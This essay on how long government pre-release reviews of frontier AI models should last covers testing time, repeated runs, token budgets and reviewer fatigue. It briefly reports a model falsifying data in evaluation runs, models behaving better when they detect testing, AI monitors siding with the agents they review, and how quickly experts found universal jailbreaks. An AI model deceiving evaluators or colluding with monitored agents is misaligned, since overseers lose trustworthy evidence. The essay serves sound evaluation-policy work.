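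Lacking a permanent head can slow an agency's review even when it has enough testers. Someone has to decide whether an ambiguous result justifies asking a company to wait, and an acting head may be less willing to argue this with a large developer. This is only a guess about CAISSI, because its recent reviews are not public.

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether the 30-day period is working. CBS News reported that the White House finished its framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. There are good reasons to keep some details private, such as the questions testers ask about weapons, but those reasons don't obviously apply to how long the government had each model, how many people tested it, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. If CAISI published those three facts for each review, Congress would have some evidence for choosing between 30 days and 90.

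The EU has a different staffing problem. Under the Code, the AI Office mostly reads what companies and their evaluators send it. This takes fewer people than running tests but still requires experts who can spot a weak argument. The chairs of the drafting group wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They thought highly of its employees but warned that there were too few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines.

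The chairs called Britain's AI Security Institute the example to follow because it recruits quickly and pays much more than governments usually do. They also noted that it has no regulation to enforce. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it could probably make better use of a 30-day review than most other reviewers, but no law requires developers to give it any time for review.

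## Does more testing time find more problems?

Reviewers find more problems when they have more time, but they usually find fewer new ones in each extra week than in the week before, and they will miss some however long they test. How quickly the gains shrink matters a good deal to a lawmaker choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day review.

Charnock and colleagues made the most direct claim about short reviews in a January 2026 paper on evaluators' access, writing that reviewers who get one to three weeks "can often only identify obvious vulnerabilities". In that time, reviewers can use existing material, such as public benchmarks and shared prompt collections, to get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design a new test, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong. With 20 business days or more, they can do all this and also rerun alarming results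 to check that they haven't overestimated the model.

Some of AISI's experience supports the view that more testing time finds more problems. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute reviewed 6,390 test transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found problems such as refusals and faults in tool use. Such problems can make a model look weaker than it is, and reviewers need time to notice them, correct the setup and rerun the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also mentions that the institute got a better hacking agent out of one model after two weeks of concentrated work on the software around it, including its instructions and the way it handled long tasks. Many of the outside reviews with published lengths lasted less than two weeks.

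The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, gave shorter times in April 2025. It wrote that a company can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days, and that testing for a particular skill attackers are thought to lack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. The AI Security Institute had earlier given a similar estimate of one to two weeks for tests that should support "meaningful conclusions". Both organisations were mainly describing tests for known dangers, while Charnock and colleagues were also considering hidden abilities. Two weeks may be enough to test for known dangers but too short to discover new ones.

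Charnock and colleagues gave an expert judgement based on published evaluation reports, other research and discussions with experts. They assumed that the number of reviewers stays the same however long the review lasts. They did not count how many flaws reviewers found each week. That would have been difficult because they knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, so there were hardly any long reviews to compare with short ones.

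### Why each extra week finds less

A simple formula shows why the gains shrink. Suppose a flaw has probability *p* of showing up on any given day of testing. Reviewers miss it on one day with probability 1 − *p*, and they miss it every day for *n* days with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they find it within *n* days is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1, reviewers have a 41% chance of finding the flaw in five days and an 88% chance in 20 days.

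A hypothetical model has 30 flaws. Ten are easy to find (*p* = 0.1), ten are hard (*p* = 0.01) and ten are very hard (*p* = 0.001). The table gives the average number that reviewers would find.

| Flaws | 5 days | 20 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 hard | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 very hard | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All 30 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 15.1 |

In the first five days, reviewers find nearly one new flaw a day. Over the next 15 days they find one about every two and a half days, and over the last 40 days one about every nine days. After 60 days they have found almost all the easy flaws, but half of the 30 flaws remain.

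The example fits what Charnock and colleagues said about obvious vulnerabilities only because it assumes many flaws are hard to find. If all 30 were easy, reviewers would find about 26 of them in 20 days and have little reason to continue. If all 30 were very hard, reviewers would find 0.6 in 20 days and 1.7 in 60, a nearly constant but very low rate.

Nobody knows the mix of easy and hard flaws in a frontier model. Reviewers could learn something about it by recording when they found each flaw, since a steep drop in new findings would suggest they were running out of easy ones. They could also have two teams test separately and compare lists. If each team found ten flaws and five were on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20.

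But this estimate can be far too low. In the invented example, two teams working separately for 20 days would each find about 10.8 flaws, and about eight would be on both lists. The estimate would be between 14 and 15 flaws, but there are 30. The lists overlap so much because both teams find the easy flaws, and the overlap is little help in estimating how many harder ones there are.

The formula makes several assumptions that don't hold in real reviews. It treats each day as an independent try, but testers learn from their failures, which can raise *p*, and eventually run out of ideas, which lowers it. It also assumes that testers are as alert on day 60 as on day one, that the model stays the same, and that reviewers keep using the same methods.

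The last assumption matters most for the length of a review. Suppose a team with 20 days spends the first ten building a better method and finds no flaws while doing so. With the new method, it has a 5% chance per day of finding each hard or very hard flaw, and the same chance as before of finding each easy one. In the remaining ten days it finds about 14.5 flaws. With the old method it would have found 10.8 in the full 20 days and needed about 52 days to find 14.5. A team with only five days would not have had time to build the new method, which is probably the best argument for a review of several weeks.

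But the team could also have built the method before the model arrived. It would then have found 8.6 flaws in five days, nearly twice as many as with the old method. So good preparation can partly make up for a short review, at least when reviewers can predict what kind of flaw to look for.

More testers can help too. Four people find as many flaws in five days as one person does in 20 if each of them searches independently, but people with the same training and tools try many of the same things. Adding a virologist to a team of three hackers therefore probably helps more than adding a fourth hacker.

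### How many runs are enough?

Reviewers also need time to repeat tests, because a model can fail at a task once and succeed on the next attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

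Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 7% to 65%. If AISI had run 100 attempts and seen 30 successes, the interval would have been about 21% to 40%. Ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide, so the number of runs needed rises quickly as the interval narrows.

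Ten runs were enough to show that the model could complete the range. That may matter most for a release decision, because an attacker can try again. Even with a 7% success rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. Early reports gave GPT-5.5 two completions in ten on the same range, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives it three. With so few attempts, that difference should hardly change anyone's conclusions about the model.

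Reviewers need many more runs to show that something does not happen. If a model behaves well in all *n* runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This follows from the formula for missed flaws, because a model that misbehaves at rate *r* has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%. Reviewers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%, and the model could still misbehave in 1,000 of a million similar tasks from users.

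A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. In Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise. If that is its true rate, a reviewer who ran the exercise only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. Even 10,000 runs of one exercise reveal little about how the model would behave in a different one.

Reviewers can skip further runs once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces software that monitors results during a test and stops it when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The software cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in nine settings without changing the overall conclusions, according to *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind it. The trial had 200 questions with ten attempts at each, so 60 to 860 of the 2,000 runs would have been enough.

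These savings came from public benchmarks in areas like mathematics and writing, and AISI acknowledges that a test with fewer planned runs would save less. The savings would also be smaller for the rare events that worry people most. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software requires more data before it stops, because a single success may be what the reviewers are looking for.

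### Models that work for many hours

The best measurements of how effort affects discovery measure effort in computing rather than days. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared models' scores under different limits on the tokens they could use for a task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the limit from one million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

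Raising the token limit in testing can greatly increase a model's overall rating. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long they would take a human expert. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. A reviewer who used only the lower limit would have seriously underestimated the model.

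If a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the score shows only the minimum the model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. METR (2026) similarly notes that a plain score is good enough only where more spending would hardly change it. Some tests reach that point quickly. On HealthBench, a set of health tasks, every model AISI tried stopped improving within AISI's usual limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

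Reviewers with more money can buy more computing and run 100 separate attempts at once on 100 computers. But extra computers do little to shorten a single long attempt, because its steps depend on one another. A review must therefore last at least as long as its longest attempt.

This minimum is already days long for some tests. The median run of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. Suppose reviewers need three rounds: one that exposes a mistake in the setup, one for the real test, and one after the developer has changed something. Three such runs take more than five days, even if they run back to back with no time to read the results in between. In a three-day window, reviewers could finish only one round and would have no time to repeat it if something went wrong.

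The testing time needed could grow as models take on longer work. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. In one test by the research organisation Epoch, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs from scratch. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 4.7 million an hour. At that speed, a billion tokens would take about nine days, so an attempt of that length would not fit in a one-week review.

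Newer models can also work faster, which can reduce the testing time needed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time on Zero Energy. AISI's pattern comes only from cyber and software tasks, varies a lot between them, and may not hold for other work. AISI is also trying to use runs with smaller budgets to predict how a model would do with a very large one. If that works, reviewers may be able to skip some of the longest tests.

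Until then, a short review makes models look weakest on long tasks, because reviewers have to cut those tasks off first. This bias matters because much of the concern about frontier models is that they could carry out long attacks without human help. AISI has complained that rapid releases leave less time for tests just as the tests are getting longer.

### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

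The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak came from testing biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

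All of these times fit into about one working day. A few days therefore seems long enough for good reviewers to show that such a system has a serious weakness. Safeguards may still need a longer review, because finding one way in doesn't show how many others there are. The developer also has to repair the weakness, and reviewers have to check the repair and try to find another way in.

The number of these rounds depends heavily on how much time is available. Suppose the experts need one day to break the safeguards and the developer needs two days to repair them. In 20 working days, they can complete six rounds and start a seventh. In five days, they can complete one round and break the repaired version, but the developer won't have enough time to finish the second repair. If the safeguards improve and each attack takes a week instead of a day, even 20 days allow only two complete rounds and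 part of a third.

How much testing time a particular model will need is hard to predict. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI likewise found big differences between companies, which it attributed mostly to how much effort each had made. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's comparison, scores on a general science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks. So a law that gave reviewers more time with more capable models would not necessarily give them more time where the safeguards are harder to test.

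The published times also come from very few attempts, and each depends partly on luck. If an expert has a one in seven chance of success each hour, the average time is seven hours, but the expert still has about a 21% chance of failing for the first ten. A single time of six or seven hours therefore can't show whether one system is slightly stronger than another. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours is much harder to explain by luck, particularly because the faster attack used a weakness that was already public, while the slower one required the expert to invent something new.

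Some companies continue the search after release with bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report a way around the safeguards. AISI mentions these as a way to find attacks that are spreading on the internet. A bounty can attract people with much more varied ideas than a small team, who are less likely to keep finding the same flaws. But a month without reports is hard to interpret unless the company knows how many people tried and for how long. Failed attempts by ten people who each gave up after an hour are much weaker evidence that the safeguards work than failed attempts by 1,000 people who worked all weekend.

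### What people discover after release

Some abilities show up only after outsiders build new tools around a released model. AISI used a public software engineering test to compare models with only basic tools to the best agents outside developers had built from them. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better tools raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period AISI studied, the newest model with basic tools did worse than the best agent built from the previous generation.

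A reviewer who tested one of those models before release with basic tools would have underestimated what people could soon do with it. More time would have helped if the reviewer had used it to build better tools, but a small team is unlikely to think of everything that thousands of developers will try over the following months. The gap had narrowed by AISI's most recent tests, but AISI was unsure whether it would stay narrow. It may have narrowed because the software test had become too easy, or because developers had not had time to build tools for the latest models.

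Developers can't delay a model's release until every tool for it exists, because people will keep inventing new ones. In 2024, AISI suggested testing again whenever something important changes, such as when a company connects a model to web search or lets customers train it further, or when outsiders publish a new way to build agents. These later tests can find problems that did not exist during the original review. But they can't prevent harm that has already happened, so they are a poor substitute for catching flaws that reviewers could have found before release.

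### What more time can't fix

A long review is less useful if it tests a different checkpoint from the one people will use. After AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the better result on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. Another month of testing the older checkpoint would have measured its success rate more accurately but would not have shown what the newer one could do.

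Technical problems can also prevent the most useful test. Digital Watch reported that AISI could not check GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards because of a configuration issue, so AISI needed a working copy of the final version more than extra days.

Running a test more times does not fix its weaknesses. AISI's set of short cyber tasks has only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit on tokens. Running them again would not show how much more the model could do. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders to notice an intruder, so more runs would not show whether a model could break into a well-guarded network.

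A model's failure on a test can be just as uninformative. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. More attempts might have led to the same obstacle. Starting the model beyond the office network could have answered the question fairly quickly. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a reassuring result in a trial with people may come from the trial's design or from too few participants.

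Some flaws also depend on conditions that a review doesn't include. A few testers can't reproduce everything that millions of people will ask a model, the private files they will share with it or the software they will connect to it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, depended partly on many agents exchanging messages. If a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, running the test for longer will mostly show reviewers more of the same good behaviour.

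## Do reviewers tire or lose attention?

Reviewers who are looking for something rare probably start to miss more of it within about half an hour. The evidence that their judgement gets worse over a working day is much weaker, and the effect of several weeks of reviewing is unclear. If reviewers become less alert over time, a long review will find less than a formula that treats every day alike would predict.

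People use the word "fatigue" for several different problems. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Decision fatigue is a claimed decline in the quality of a person's decisions after they have made many in a row. People may also wear out over weeks of hard work. Each problem needs its own evidence, because a ten-minute break might restore someone's attention but do little for their exhaustion after a month of late nights.

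### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, who lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour. To reproduce the problem in a laboratory, he built a clock with a pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second. Participants had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double jump. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and participants noticed fewer double jumps after the first half hour.

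Other researchers have repeatedly found the same decline. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically happens within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes sooner in harder tasks.

A watcher may report fewer signals for two quite different reasons, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain in their history of the research. The person may have become worse at telling signals from everything else (lower sensitivity), or may want to be surer before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Suppose *H* is the share of real signals that someone reports, and *F* is the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake. Sensitivity is then

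d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

For example, a reader starts by flagging 80% of the bad transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones, so sensitivity (d′) is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. An hour later the reader flags only 60% of the bad ones. If the reader now flags 3% of the harmless ones, d′ is still about 2.1, and the reader has only become more reluctant to flag transcripts. If the reader still flags 10% of the harmless ones, d′ has fallen to about 1.5. A supervisor might correct the reluctance by asking the reader to flag every doubtful case, but that would not restore lost sensitivity.

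Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decline comes from people becoming stricter or less sensitive. A 1970s review of about 30 newer studies, roughly half of them from industry, found that people consistently became stricter over time, while their sensitivity often did not fall. When it did, it fell by about 20%.

The results of a 1995 meta-analysis were more worrying. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of its 138 experimental conditions, which came from 42 studies. The average fall from the start of a session to the end was about 0.7 times the ordinary variation in scores (an effect size of 0.71). The table shows how the effect differed by task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

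| Kind of task | Slow stream of events | Fast stream of events |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sights or sounds, all present at once | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Compare symbols, all present at once | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Compare a sight or sound with one in memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Compare a symbol with one in memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Someone reading transcripts of an AI model's behaviour works with symbols and spends minutes on each item, so the closest matches are the slow tasks with symbols. Only four of the 138 conditions were of that kind. One showed no loss and the other three averaged 0.78. Some of the tasks with symbols were also much simpler than working out whether a model meant to deceive someone. In one experiment, people had to spot zeros among blurry digits.

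Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may also not be real. Many participants raise almost no false alarms from the start, so when they become stricter about what they report, only their correct detections can fall much, and the formula treats this as lost sensitivity. One group of critics tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals, with words for other animals added as decoys. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the critics counted all the answers, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the decoys. The apparent loss may also come from people who stop looking for a while and think about something else. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset to allow for such lapses, the evidence for lost sensitivity disappeared.

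Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude from this that sensitivity never falls. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI models. Studies of programmers checking code, or of radiologists reading scans late in a shift, would be a better guide, because those readers also work through complicated material at their own pace. But the laboratory results give good reason to expect that someone who spends hours reading ordinary transcripts in search of a rare bad one will miss problems.

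### Deciding one case after another

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of the day and just after each break, but close to 0% of the time by the end of each session.

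Refusing seems to have been the easier choice. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions tended to leave things as they were.

This explanation holds only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, collected more data and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

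Scheduling could produce a similar pattern even if the cases came in random order. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all requests succeeded, the favourable share of the cases that still fit would be

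0.36 × 0.12 ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The long case then opens the next session, which makes the judge look generous after lunch. For this to happen, the judge must guess roughly how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the simulated drop was much smaller, at roughly 15%, partly because he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original researchers had.

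Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole boards with two new colleagues. Their working paper, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), analysed 804 newly collected rulings and kept the late cases. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The researchers tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. The involvement of lawyers didn't account for the pattern either. The order of cases now seems fairly likely to have affected these judges, but by perhaps half as much as the 2011 figures suggested. Tiredness, hunger and mood could all be responsible.

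A refusal isn't necessarily a mistake, so a change in how often judges refuse parole doesn't prove that they judged worse. But Meier and colleagues report that prisoners who got parole because their cases happened to come early in a session were less likely to return to prison than similar prisoners whose cases came late and who were refused. If that is right, at least some of the late refusals were probably bad decisions, though the evidence is indirect.

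### Does willpower run out?

Much of the theory behind decision fatigue comes from research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited supply. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) describe their early meta-analysis, which put the effect at *d* = 0.62. Rested people scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on average than depleted people, so a typical rested person would do better than about 73% of the depleted ones. When other researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the result was close to zero.

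Large replications have mostly agreed with the lower figure. A project with 23 laboratories and more than 2,100 participants found no effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the project's tiring task lacked two of the three features that made the original task demanding. But *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) later tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each using one of two procedures. It found an effect of *d* = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. At that size, a typical rested person would do better than about 52% of the depleted group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

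There may still be a small effect. When Vohs and colleagues included participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. A separate project with 12 laboratories found an effect of 0.10. These experiments were much shorter than a working day, so they are better evidence against the theory than against the idea that people tire at work.

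### Nurses at the end of a shift

Studies of real workplaces have often reported patterns that look like decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* mentions earlier research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients they saw in a half-day but only about 20% of the last.

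Such patterns may arise because different patients come at different times. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) gets around this problem by studying a Swedish telephone service whose nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-point scale. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and calls reach both groups in a nearly random order. The nurses finishing their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four.

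The researchers expected tired nurses to take shortcuts, either by giving higher ratings to be safe or by giving their own usual rating more often. They registered their predictions and methods before they had access to the new data. In about 9,600 afternoon calls, they found no meaningful difference between the two groups. They also compared calls before and after breaks, and the small differences were opposite to what they would expect from decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the results were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

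The same data would have looked like evidence of decision fatigue to anyone who examined only the time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the difference probably reflects who calls at night and which clinics are open. In most earlier studies, including some on cancer screening, researchers analyzed existing records without a plan fixed in advance, so they could easily have mistaken a pattern like this for fatigue.

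This is the strongest of the workplace studies, but the nurses' work differs from that of AI reviewers in important ways. Software guides the nurses through each call, and the typical call lasts less than seven minutes. A reviewer who has to decide whether a strange transcript shows deception may have no such guide and may need hours. The researchers also didn't measure how tired the nurses felt or check whether their ratings were correct.

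*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate after issuing many forecasts in one day. But the same decline would appear if analysts left the companies they understood least until last, even if they weren't tired. I would not plan AI reviews around a large decline in judgement over an ordinary working day, though a small one is possible.

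### Over the weeks of a review

People can get better at watching for rare signals with practice. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that participants detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next. Reviewers who spend several weeks with one model may likewise learn its normal behaviour, which could outweigh some fatigue.

Colombian health workers' self-reported decision fatigue and compassion fatigue both tended to fall over time during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Compassion and decision fatigue among healthcare workers during COVID-19 pandemic*. Compassion fatigue is the exhaustion that can come from caring for people who suffer. These results reflect how the workers felt, not how accurately they worked, and those worst affected may have left or stopped answering.

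Red-teamers may have to read about violence, abuse or weapons for weeks, and the strain could build up even if they stay attentive. Hospital staff are a poor guide to how quickly it would build up. Even if reviewers don't start to miss things, employers have reason to limit this work because it could harm them.

Lost sleep is a more definite danger to accuracy. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects of sleep loss on reaction-time tests, even those as short as three minutes. Meier and colleagues mention a study that used the change to summer time to show that sleepy judges rule more harshly. A team that works until midnight to finish in one week may therefore be in worse condition than one that spreads the same work over three weeks.

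### How tiredness affects the length of a review

Automated tests don't tire, but people still have to design them, read the transcripts and decide what the results mean. Designing a test is varied work that someone can stop and resume the next day. Reading transcripts is most like watching Mackworth's clock, and deciding what the results mean is more like the work of the judges and nurses.

Reading 500 transcripts, as in the earlier example, would take about 83 hours. Four people reading eight hours a day can finish in under three days. If they read only four hours a day and do other work in between, they need a little over five days. The total amount of reading is the same, but the longer schedule gives each person more rest from reading.

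Even tired readers usually find more problems if they have time to read more. Suppose 20 of the 500 transcripts contain a serious problem. Fresh readers who catch 80% of the problems in what they read, but have time for only half the transcripts, would find 8 on average. Tired readers who catch 60% and read all 500 would find 12. They would find fewer than the fresh readers only if their detection rate fell below 40%.

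Most of the research on fatigue covers minutes or hours, such as a two-hour session watching a clock, a judge's morning or a nurse's shift. It can help a team decide how long one person should read without a break and how many cases to assign in a row. It doesn't show whether a legislator should require 30 days of review or 90.

### Breaks and planted cases

Breaks are easy to provide and have good experimental support. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The Swedish nurses decided in much the same way before and after their breaks, so breaks may help reviewers' attention more than their judgement.

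Telling people how well they are doing also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without feedback and by 0.40 with it. In a real review, though, a supervisor can't normally give such feedback, because nobody knows which transcripts contain a problem that everyone has missed.

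A supervisor can get around this difficulty by adding transcripts with known problems to the pile and telling readers that some are planted, but not which ones. Adding 25 to the 500 would take about four more hours of reading. The supervisor could then tell readers what they had missed, and compare how many planted cases they caught early and late in a session. Evaluators could use the same records to measure their accuracy over a whole review, instead of guessing it from experiments in which people watched a clock.

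Planted cases may also keep readers more alert by making problems less rare. In a 1969 experiment, people looked at rows of six disks and reported when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and people detected a greater proportion of the larger disks when they were more common. They also raised more false alarms, so a team that plants many cases should allow time to check the extra flags. Since a supervisor can plant only kinds of problems people already know about, a good score doesn't show that readers would notice a new kind.

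### Second readers and fresh teams

A second reader can catch problems the first one missed. If each reader misses 40% of the problems and their misses are independent, both will miss 16%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because subtle problems are hard for everyone to spot. The second reading also doubles the work, to about 167 hours for the 500 transcripts. If each reader wrongly flags 3% of the 480 harmless transcripts, one reader produces about 14 false flags and two produce about 28.

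A team with limited time could save the second reading for transcripts that would affect the release decision, plus a random sample of the rest. The second reader should not see the first reader's conclusions, because they may then repeat the first reader's mistakes.

Replacing the whole team halfway through is harder to justify if the only aim is to reduce tiredness. In laboratory studies, attention declines within an hour and improves after a short rest, so swapping readers during the day should provide much of the same benefit. New people may have new ideas about where to look, but they first have to learn how the model and the tests work. The case for replacing the original team is much stronger if its members have been losing sleep or reading disturbing material for weeks.

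### Can AI do the tedious reading?

An AI reader can go through many transcripts without its attention fading as a person's does, and pick out a smaller number for people to read. Suppose it flags 50 of the 500 transcripts, including 18 of the 20 with serious problems. A person reading only the flagged transcripts would find a serious problem in 36% of what they read instead of 4%, and would need about eight hours instead of 83. This should make it easier to stay alert, although the person might also become too ready to see problems.

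The two problems that the AI missed are now among the 450 transcripts that nobody plans to read. If a person reads a random tenth of those, the sample has only about a 19% chance of including either problem, and the person still has to notice it. This is also the most monotonous reading in the review, because almost every transcript in the sample is harmless.

AI readers can also make the same mistake repeatedly. METR's AI helpers at OpenAI, for example, tended to side with the agents whose records they were reading. Rest would not fix this, and a second copy of the same model would probably make the same error. A team can look for such errors by planting deceptive transcripts among those the AI reads, too, and by having a person check the original record before the team relies on any finding that could change the release decision.

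## What do drug, aircraft and environmental reviews show?

American agencies have spent months or years reviewing drugs, aircraft and large building projects, much longer than the periods covered by the fatigue experiments. Researchers and official inquiries have since examined how some of those decisions turned out. The evidence on drugs is the most useful for judging how long a review should last, because later warnings and withdrawals give a rough measure of how sound each approval was.

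### Years of trials, months of review

Most of the ten years that people say it takes to approve a new drug is spent on trials, which the company runs. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) report in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that human trials take five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. After the trials, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application of up to 100,000 pages. The agency's staff check whether the evidence supports approval, for which doses and uses, and with what warnings.

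The FDA now aims to review an ordinary new drug in ten months, after trials that take five to ten years. Outside reviewers of AI models have to do much of the testing as well as judge the results, usually within days or weeks. So neither period applies directly to AI. Reviewers could get much further in a few weeks if developers had to provide finished evidence at the start, as drug companies do.

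Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for its reviews. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews by a target date. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was twelve months, cut to ten after 1997. Median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

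The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its review targets. But a drug whose review ran late stayed off the market until the FDA decided, whereas under the proposed American AI Security Act a developer could release a model once the government's time to review it ran out.

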